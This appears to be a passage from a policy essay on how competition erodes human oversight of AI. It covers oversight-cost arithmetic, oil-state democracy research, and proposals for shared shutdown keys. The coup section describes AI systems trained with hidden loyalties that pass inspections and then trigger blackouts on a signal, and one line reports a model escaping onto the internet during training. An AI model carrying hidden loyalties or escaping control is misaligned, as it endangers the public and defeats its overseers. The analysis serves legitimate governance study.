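*e*^((*g* − *c*)*t*) / *e*^(*gt*) = *e*^(−*ct*)

The growth rate *g* cancels out, so the result is the same in a booming industry as in a stagnant one.

| Yearly cost of oversight (*c*) | Relative size after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
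|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 10% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

By the same arithmetic, a citizens' fund that pays out money shrinks relative to the holdings of owners who reinvest. But a smaller company can survive for decades beside a larger one. If oversight costs 2% a year, the company with oversight is still two thirds of its rival's size after 20 years. At 10%, it is one seventh of its rival's size, and the rival can outspend it on almost everything.

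The cost of keeping a human operator will probably rise as AI speeds up everything except human decisions. If the cost starts at 1% and doubles every five years, the company will be 34% of its rival's size after 20 years, compared with 82% if the cost stays at 1%. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Governments could therefore make keeping an operator less expensive by shifting some of these legally imposed costs onto machines.

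A rule that binds every company in a country slows them all by *c*, so complying doesn't put any of them behind the others. Montana's shutdown clause might have done this for the state's infrastructure operators if legislators hadn't removed it. But companies abroad still grow at *g*, so the national industry falls behind them at the rate in the table. A government can protect its home market by applying the rule to everyone who sells there, as the EU does with its AI Act, but that doesn't help its exporters in other markets.

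Oversight can also pay for itself by preventing failures. If a company has λ failures a year on average, and each destroys a fraction *L* of its size, failures lower its average growth by −λ ln(1 − *L*). One failure every ten years that destroys 30% of the company lowers growth by about 3.6 percentage points a year. Halving the number of failures would recover 1.8 points, which offsets most of a 2% oversight cost but less than a fifth of a 10% cost.

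Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case of competition eroding safety. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet for about 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Caution would have been far cheaper, but Boeing's managers could not be sure of that in advance, and they were already losing orders to Airbus.

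Competition can even reward a company for taking a bad risk. In the example above, a company without oversight has a 14% chance of getting through 20 years with no failure. If ten such companies compete and their failures are independent, there is a 77% chance that at least one will have no failure. A company that had one failure, and whose oversight cost 2% a year, would be less than half the size of that lucky company. Investors and managers would study the lucky company and might well conclude that it was right to go without oversight.

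### Cranes, cockpits and a dropped pledge

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have kept human roles by contract. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, closed the ports with a three-day strike in October 2024, and in February 2025 its members ratified a six-year contract with the employers' group. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows semi-automated equipment only on terms that protect jobs. It covers container terminals along both coasts, so a terminal that keeps its crane drivers doesn't lose cargo to an automated one nearby.

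The threat of another strike keeps this arrangement in place, and the contract expires on 30 September 2030. Meanwhile, shippers can send some cargo through Los Angeles and Long Beach, where the West Coast union has accepted automated terminals. But the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If that is still true, keeping the dockworkers costs little, and the contract is a weak counterexample to step 1. It would face a harder test if automated ports became much faster. The contract also protects jobs more directly than control, although workers who can stop a port have some say in how its owners run it.

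Airliners have two pilots on duty because a regulator requires it. Some manufacturers and airlines wanted to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise on long flights while the other rested. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study that found insufficient evidence that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The lone pilot could fall ill or asleep and would have no colleague to catch mistakes, and the resting pilot could be groggy after waking.

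The agency's power to approve aircraft and crew rules keeps both pilots in the cockpit. Anyone who wants to remove one has to show that the change is safe, so both stay if the evidence is uncertain. Under most of the AI rules described earlier, a company can automate first, and the regulator then has to show that something is wrong. The finding applies to today's cockpits, however, and could lapse as soon as a manufacturer demonstrates equal safety with a new design. Competitive pressure to remove a pilot could also return if another country's regulator approved smaller crews first.

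A voluntary commitment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, didn't last as well. From 2023, its safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what step 1 predicts, because the company made its restraint depend on its position in the race. The change shows that Anthropic's leaders expected a pause to hurt the company, though they may have misjudged how much.

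| Commitment | Institution | Force holding it in place | When it could lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on port automation | Contract between union and employers | The threat of a strike | 30 September 2030 |
| Two pilots on duty | European aviation regulator | Power to refuse approval | When a new cockpit proves equally safe |
| Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic's own policy | The company's leaders and reputation | Lapsed on 24 February 2026 |

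The union and the regulator could each penalize a company for defecting, and each also covered that company's main rivals. Anthropic's pledge carried no such penalty and didn't cover its main rivals. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit the model, because the commitment that weakened was the one that put a single company at a disadvantage.

### Closing off the most competitive option

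Changing what companies can deploy would relieve the pressure on all of them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that only systems with all three can replace people wholesale, and wants governments to prevent anyone from building them. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which may be very capable as long as it doesn't combine all three and people can control it.

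He proposes four measures:

- Governments would require developers to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
- They would cap that computing power by law and through security features in AI chips, to limit how capable systems become and how fast they operate.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from it.
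- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone built or deployed them, with lighter rules for weaker or more specialised ones.

This plan is attractive because no manager has to give up an advantage that a rival keeps. It is also easier to enforce than most bans, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Its weak point is the cap on computing power. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, a system that now needs 30 times the limit would fit under it after five years. Regulators would have to lower the cap repeatedly, against the wishes of every company that had planned to stay just below it.

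The plan would also allow much of the grid company's automation. A system that sets the hourly schedule is autonomous and may be better at it than any engineer, but it does only one job. Companies could still automate operational control one narrow task at a time, and operators would lose their skills just as fast. But companies couldn't lawfully buy a general system that sets their goals, negotiates with the regulator and rewrites the investment plan. Aguirre's proposal is therefore better suited to protecting strategic oversight than to keeping people able to run the grid.

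### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

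Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him the same day.

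Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but argue that companies that slow down together give customers less for their money. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, cited in Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026), considers joint safety tests lawful but thinks a pact to slow innovation would be legally vulnerable. If so, each American company may lawfully slow down alone, the option that hurts it most, while an agreement that would remove that disadvantage could be illegal. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) nevertheless calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

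OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of them got onto the internet during training on 20 September. It resumed training 11 days later, according to the Infobae opinion column *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). OpenAI has since acknowledged that the pause made it less competitive.

Amodei (2026) called for legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists its main elements as risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop its successor, and power for regulators to block models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities.

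The waiting period shows why companies want such rules to bind everyone. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 180 days. Adding 60 to 90 days to each cycle would slow it by a quarter to a third. If the company would otherwise double in size each year, and its growth fell by a quarter, *c* would be about 17%, and after four years the company would be half the size of a rival that didn't wait. The actual effect would be smaller, since staff could do other work during the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which would slow it by about 7% on the same assumptions.

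Anthropic has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company had raised $81 billion in a share offering days earlier. The decision counts against the crudest version of step 1, which holds that no company facing serious rivals can hold back. But a single six-week delay sets a company back much less than a loss repeated every year. A company that triples in size every year would end up about 12% smaller than without the delay, and would then grow as fast as before. The money it had just raised may also have made the delay easier for Anthropic to bear.

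Amodei believes competition can also raise standards. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. In the model, a practice that attracts better staff has a lower *c* and might even speed growth. This probably works for visible practices that don't slow a company much, but a rival seems less likely to give up a third of its pace to attract recruits.

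Early experience with outside evaluators suggests that companies can weaken voluntary promises without withdrawing them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

No law had followed by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. He has a point about costs, since a safety programme that costs $5 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales and 10% for one with $50 million. A rule that binds everyone can remove the cost advantage that careless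 companies have over careful ones, but it can also give large companies an advantage over small ones. Legislators could reduce the large companies' advantage by applying the rule only above a certain level of capability or computing power.

Commercial pressure on OpenAI has meanwhile grown. Infobae cites press reports that the company's revenue barely rose between late September and late November, and that its president told staff revenue was now their guiding star. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the revenue figures, but if they are right, the next few months will show whether it remains restrained while revenue growth is slow.

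### Grids without rivals

Step 1 is probably weakest for power grids. Building a second set of wires would be wasteful, so governments usually grant one company a monopoly in each area and set its prices. Households can't switch to a network with fewer operators. If the regulator approves the cost of human oversight, the company adds it to customers' bills without losing business to a rival. The fallback in the earlier example cost €6 million a year, or €6 per household, and a company that recovers that sum from customers who can't leave has little reason to avoid it.

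In many countries, the grid monopoly covers only the wires and the control room. Power stations compete to sell electricity every hour or more often, and traders compete to predict its price. Machines will probably take over those decisions wherever speed is profitable. The control room is protected from this competition, and certified operators still work there after nearly two decades of cheaper computing.

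Rivalry between states can still affect a company that has no commercial rivals. Suppose the grid company takes 15 months to connect a new data centre because of human review and public hearings, while an automated planner in another country takes three. The company loses nothing it can measure, but its government sees investment and perhaps military advantage going abroad, so the energy minister orders the regulator to shorten the review. Homeland Security Newswire reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development for fear of losing ground to China, and the same fear could justify faster decisions about the electricity that AI needs.

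Treaties could in principle do between countries what a common rule does within one, but each side would have to be able to check the other's compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a nuclear treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. They find no comparable test for AI systems. An inspector could check human control of a grid by watching staff run it without AI, which is easier than examining a model, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors into the control room they most want to protect. Even well-established treaties can also lapse, as the last one limiting American and Russian warheads did in February 2026.

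AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules before seeking international agreement. That seems right for grids, because military rivalry gives each government its own reason to keep a manual fallback. Ukraine's crews restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack, and a state that expects an attack needs people who can do the same. Operators and drills also account for a tiny part of the price of electricity, so removing them would give a country almost no competitive advantage.

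Slow human review of large plans is more vulnerable to competition, because a country might gain a year by skipping it. Rules about who staffs the control room don't protect this review.

### Data that could settle it

Most of the dispute is about the size of *c*, which researchers could measure by matching companies in the same industry that give AI systems different amounts of authority, then comparing their growth. Suppose chance makes the growth of two well-matched companies differ by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a year. Following 20 pairs for five years would give 100 observations and, if these were independent, a standard error of 1 point. That would be just enough to detect a *c* of 2%. A *c* of 10% would show up much sooner, so if step 1 is right about fast-moving industries, the evidence needn't take long to collect.

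Growth figures alone would be misleading, because a company whose managers approve whatever the AI system recommends would appear to have human oversight that barely slows its growth. Researchers would also need records of how long people took over each decision, how often they changed the outcome, and whether the changes helped. They should include companies that failed, because studying only the survivors would make carelessness look better than it was. They would also need to find out why companies removed people, since a protected monopoly that does so to cut costs isn't responding to competition.

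Several comparisons will become available without anyone arranging an experiment:

- If East Coast ports keep their share of cargo until 2030 while automated ports become faster, the cost of keeping dockworkers is too small to matter. If they lose share and the next contract drops the limits, step 1 gains a clear example.
- The EU's oversight duties for infrastructure are due to start in December 2027. Comparing utilities and exporting manufacturers before and after that date, inside and outside the EU, would help to separate pressure at home from pressure between countries.
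- Grid regulators could publish how long people spend reviewing each investment plan. If review times fall fastest in countries that compete for data centres, while similar monopolies elsewhere keep theirs, rivalry between states is reaching companies that have no competitors of their own.

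## Whether institutions serve people whose work they no longer need

A country could protect its grid from every rival and still end up with a grid that serves very few people. Humans would direct the grid company and staff the regulator, but according to steps 2 and 3 of the argument for gradual loss, they would stop answering to everyone else. Households would have no work to withhold and little tax to pay, and their votes would matter less and less. No country has yet had such an economy. The closest comparison is with governments funded by oil, because a small workforce can earn most of the state's money.

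### Oil income and democracy

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil wealth really makes governments neglect their people, as Drago and Laine assume.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on fuel exports five years earlier. Leaving out his other variables, such as income, religion and mineral exports, the result was

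*D*ₜ = 0.253 × *D*ₜ₋₅ − 0.0346 × *F*ₜ₋₅ + …

where *D* is the democracy score and *F* is fuel exports as a percentage of national output. A country with exports of 45%, roughly the level of Kuwait or Nigeria, loses about one and a half points in five years. A quarter of the loss carries over into the next five years, so if exports stay that high, the total loss approaches 2.1 points.

The same amount of oil does much less harm to democracy in a rich country, mainly because it makes up a smaller share of the economy. In both rich and poor countries, oil also raises incomes, which tends to make countries more democratic and so offsets part of the loss. Ross gives the example of a new oilfield that earns $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people. The country's democracy score falls by 0.93 points if its average income was previously $800 a year, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

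Ross also checked other exports, which bears directly on step 2. Minerals, which take few workers to extract, had much the same effect as oil. Food exports, which take many more workers, were associated with slightly more democracy. He suggests several reasons for the pattern. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say. It can also buy support and pay for a larger security force. Fewer people move into the industrial and service jobs from which they might organise. He found some support for each reason, though he describes these tests as crude.

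Two of the case studies he cites show the mechanism more clearly than the statistics do. Merchants in Kuwait and Qatar lost influence over their rulers after the discovery of oil. In Jordan, foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and pressure for political representation grew.

But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Researchers can allow for this with "fixed effects", which compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect, a result he reported in a footnote.

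In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on this weakness. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, leaving oil as most of its exports. Bad government would then cause the dependence on oil rather than result from it. They used data going back to 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests growing reliance was associated with more democracy.

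Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that two centuries of data can hide a change partway through. Foreign companies controlled most of the oil industry until the 1970s, when governments nationalised it and began to keep far more of the profit. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, allowing oil's effect to change at that point, and found that oil had since made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This correction seems fair because the theory is about what governments do with oil money, and many received little of it before the 1970s.

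In *Politics of the resource curse*, a later review of the research, Ross still counts many puzzles as unresolved. Latin America fits his argument poorly. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. His explanation is that the rich fear democracy less when oil revenue can pay for public services in place of their taxes. Profits from automated firms might reassure the rich in the same way, if the state could collect enough of that money.

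The evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is much better than the evidence that it destroys democracies, and this difference matters for a country that already holds free elections. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that sudden gains in resource income had no effect on the political system in democracies but made autocracies more autocratic, especially those that were not yet firmly entrenched. So the oil evidence supports a limited version of step 2. Independent income can help rulers who already ignore their people go on ignoring them, but it doesn't usually end a working democracy by itself.

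### Norway before and after oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. It had a constitution from 1814 and a government answerable to parliament from 1884. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. The first big oil discovery came at the end of 1969, so voters could already remove politicians over how they used the money.

Norway had also dealt with a similar problem in electricity. In the early 1900s, foreign investors were buying its waterfalls to generate power, and parliament responded by requiring private companies to hold a licence. From 1909, new licences ran for a limited period, after which the dam and power station passed to the state without compensation. The supreme court upheld this arrangement in 1918. When oil arrived, officials therefore had decades of experience in letting companies develop a resource without giving it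 away.

In 1972 parliament set up a state oil company and a separate directorate to regulate the industry, while a ministry made policy. The company could not simply write its own rules, and the directorate employed engineers who could question its figures. A similar licence for the grid company's automated control system might run for 15 years, after which the public would receive the software, the data and the right to choose another operator.

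Norway is weaker evidence that a state will serve people it doesn't need. Ross puts its fuel exports at 13% of national output in 1995, compared with 46% for Kuwait. Most public spending still depends on other revenue, mainly taxes, so the government has always needed its workers. Norway shows that strong institutions can handle a large windfall, but not whether they would survive if nearly all the country's income came from machines.

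### What an oil state still needs

Even governments funded by oil need people to pump it. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978, and production fell by more than half within weeks. The strike helped to bring down the shah a few months later. When Venezuelan oil workers went on strike in 2002, the government survived and dismissed about 18,000 of them, but only after two months of lost production. Oil states also need soldiers, officials and foreign customers. Full automation could remove most of these needs, so the gradual-loss argument may be right about an automated economy even if oil does less damage than Ross first estimated.

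The automated economy may also differ from an oil state in a more hopeful way. Oil money usually goes straight to the government, whereas many private companies may own the automated economy, at least at first. The government would have to tax these companies, so it would still depend on people outside it, but these would be the companies' owners. If four data centre operators paid half the region's taxes, they could expect the government to listen to them, as Kuwait's merchants once could, but households would be no better off unless they owned part of those companies.

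### AI-enabled coups

A few people might also take power deliberately, instead of gaining it as everyone else became less useful. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in the 2025 Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson discusses in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a government needs many people to help and many more to stand aside. If machines do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and obey whoever controls them, a small group no longer needs that cooperation.

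Refusal to carry out orders mattered recently in a rich democracy. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Staff and citizens blocked their way, and many of the soldiers held back. Within about two and a half hours, 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Soldiers cut power to part of the building for a few minutes, but only after the vote. An automated force might not have held back, and a grid system that obeyed the president could have cut power to the chamber before anyone voted.

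Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A president, general or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey that one person.
- Someone who builds AI systems could train them to serve a hidden master. If those systems help to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
- A small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

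A hidden loyalty is especially worrying in infrastructure. The grid company's scheduling system could pass every inspection for ten years and still cut power to the capital on a particular signal. A drill would test whether people could run the grid without the system, but would not reveal that the signal could trigger a blackout.

Drago and Laine give a reason to expect a dangerous period before automation is complete. They think companies will automate from the bottom up, first freezing junior hiring and eventually leaving only the top executives. Those executives would then have enormous power and almost no one who could refuse their orders. The same could happen in a ministry or an army. *Liberty by Design* argues that soldiers are the most important case, since most would refuse to fire on civilians even under a direct order.

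No one has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on machines that can replace many people in physical jobs. Robots may take longer to replace these workers than software takes to replace office workers. But plotters who controlled electricity, communications and payments could start with less automation, because they could make resistance very difficult without arresting everyone who resisted. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends auditing systems for hidden loyalties, giving several bodies access to the most capable AI, and training AI to refuse to help with a coup. It also argues for acting before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power, while every faction still has a reason to restrain the others. This is persuasive, because a president who already controls an automated army has little to gain from agreeing to limits on it.

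### Control over infrastructure as a prize

The danger extends to bodies set up to keep AI under control. An authority that could switch off or redirect all of a country's infrastructure would be useful in an emergency, but anyone planning a coup would want to take it over first. Egypt's government used a power of this kind during the protests of January 2011, when it cut off almost all the country's internet connections for five days and needed only a handful of companies to cooperate.

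An industry can use money to achieve the same end more quietly, through regulatory capture. Bribery is the least common form. The regulator may depend on the industry for information, its staff may hope to work there later, and the industry gains far more from each decision than any one member of the public loses.

FirstEnergy, the company at the centre of the 2003 blackout, put about $60 million into a scheme controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives. A 2019 law then gave two nuclear plants owned by its former subsidiary a subsidy of more than $1 billion. It would have cost each household at most 85 cents a month, too little for most people to notice. The company also admitted paying $4.3 million to a man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. Investigators got important evidence from a campaign worker who reported a bribe to the FBI and agreed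 to record his conversations. If software had done his job, the scheme might have lasted longer.

Several remedies would make a control body harder to take over. The delays here are rough estimates for a large power failure:

| Remedy | What an abuser has to do | Delay in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Give each region or service its own authority | Take over several bodies | None for a local fault, but 10 to 60 minutes if several must agree |
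| Require any three of five keys for a shutdown | Win over three keyholders | 5 to 15 minutes if they are on call |
| Publish every instruction given to the AI systems | Act in public view | None if publication comes afterwards, but weeks if consultation comes first |
| Require a court's approval | Persuade or defy a judge | Hours or days, or none if the court reviews the order afterwards |
| Replace members regularly | Win over new members again and again | None directly, though inexperienced members may hesitate |

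Requiring more keys makes the switch harder to misuse but also harder to use in an emergency. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of working for the plotters, and a separate 10% chance of being unreachable in a real emergency. If any one key is enough, there is a 41% chance that the plotters can use the switch, but almost no chance that it can't be used in an emergency. If all five are needed, the plotters have almost no chance of using it, but there is a 41% chance that it can't be used in an emergency. If three of the five are needed, both chances are below 1%.

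That result depends on the keyholders being independent. If the president appoints all five and can dismiss them, winning over the president may be enough. It would be safer to let parliament, the courts, the regions, the grid operators and a randomly chosen citizens' panel each appoint one.

A system of shared keys already protects part of the internet. To sign the records at the top of its naming system, at least three of seven trusted volunteers normally have to attend a ceremony and unlock the equipment. In February 2020 a safe wouldn't open, which delayed the ceremony by several days but did no harm because the organisers schedule the work well in advance. Grid operators, however, don't know in advance when a fault will occur. Once the 2003 blackout began to spread uncontrollably, it reached most of the people it affected in about seven minutes, so a vote among keyholders would have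 come too late.

The best compromise is probably to make small, brief actions easy and large or lasting ones hard. A single operator could disconnect up to 15% of demand for an hour. The limit can't be much lower, because the disconnection that might have stopped the 2003 blackout was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load. Cutting off a whole city, or disconnecting customers for more than an hour, would take three keys, and the order would lapse after 48 hours unless a court confirmed it. If the fallback works, switching an AI system off should also take fewer keys than giving it new instructions, because a shutdown would hand the grid to its staff, while new instructions could serve whoever wrote them.

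An expiry date on an emergency order works badly if the official who issued the order can also renew it. In May 2025 the US energy secretary used an emergency power to keep a Michigan coal plant open for 90 days beyond its planned closure, then renewed the order when it ran out. The state's attorney general disputed that there was any emergency. Whether or not there was one, someone other than the issuing official should decide whether an emergency continues.

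*Liberty by Design* recommends assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and designing institutions to survive that. Publishing the instructions given to automated systems would help, because courts and opponents could object to them before the tyrant has complete control. Some instructions would reveal weaknesses to hackers, so a court or a parliamentary committee might have to see those first.

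### Protection for people who don't work

Rights, habits and elections may lead states to keep serving people whose work is no longer needed. Rich countries spend about 8% of national output on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work again. They also care for severely disabled people who have never been able to work. Many of these countries ended conscription after the Cold War, yet their social spending kept rising. Much of this would be hard to explain if states served only people who were useful to them.

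Pensioners are an imperfect test, though, because they vote in large numbers, many have children who work, and most workers expect to need a pension themselves. Step 2 is only the claim that usefulness is part of the reason institutions serve people, and a society can support a minority who don't work because the majority still does.

Famines are a harder test, because their victims often have no work that anyone will pay for. In Bengal in 1943, up to three million people died under a colonial government that did not answer to them. Many were rural labourers whose wages no longer bought enough food. When a severe drought hit the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, an elected government created relief jobs for nearly five million people at the peak and avoided a major famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued from such cases that no working democracy with a free press has had a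 major famine, because governments that let voters starve face criticism and lose elections. These cases are better evidence for the value of votes than pensions are, though famine relief costs much less than supporting a whole population permanently.

Protection can also disappear once those institutions are gone. Between January 1940 and August 1941, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. Doctors chose the victims partly from forms that asked what work each patient could do. By then the regime had abolished free elections and brought the courts under its control. The contrast with Maharashtra suggests that people without economic value can depend on working elections and courts for their safety.

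Alaska is a milder example from a working democracy. Oil has paid for most of the state's general budget for decades, and residents have paid no state income tax since 1980 and receive a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore it, but the legislature has mostly kept paying less than the old formula would provide. Elections continued and still influenced policy even though the state no longer relied on taxing residents' income, but they didn't fully protect the dividend.

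So step 2 looks too pessimistic about established democracies in the short run. Step 3 is harder to dismiss, because votes and rights have always depended on people to enforce them. South Korea's parliament was able to end martial law partly because soldiers hesitated to stop lawmakers. If obedient machines replaced those soldiers, a long history of elections might offer much less protection. AI agents that refuse illegal orders could provide some of the resistance that soldiers did, but only if nobody could secretly retrain them.

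Researchers could test this as automation spreads by comparing regions where the share of public revenue from wages falls at different speeds. If services for ordinary people declined fastest where that share fell fastest, even under the same election laws, that would be strong evidence for step 2. Researchers should look separately at groups with neither work nor votes, such as children in care and recent immigrants, because their services might be cut first. If those groups kept their protection for 20 years in places that hardly needed human labour, the case for relying on rights would be much stronger.

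Security forces need a separate test. One would arise if a government automated most of its police, left several bodies able to stop the automated police, and then lost a court case or an election that its leaders badly wanted to win. Obeying the result would be strong evidence against step 3, while changing the machines' instructions the week before the vote would be evidence for it.
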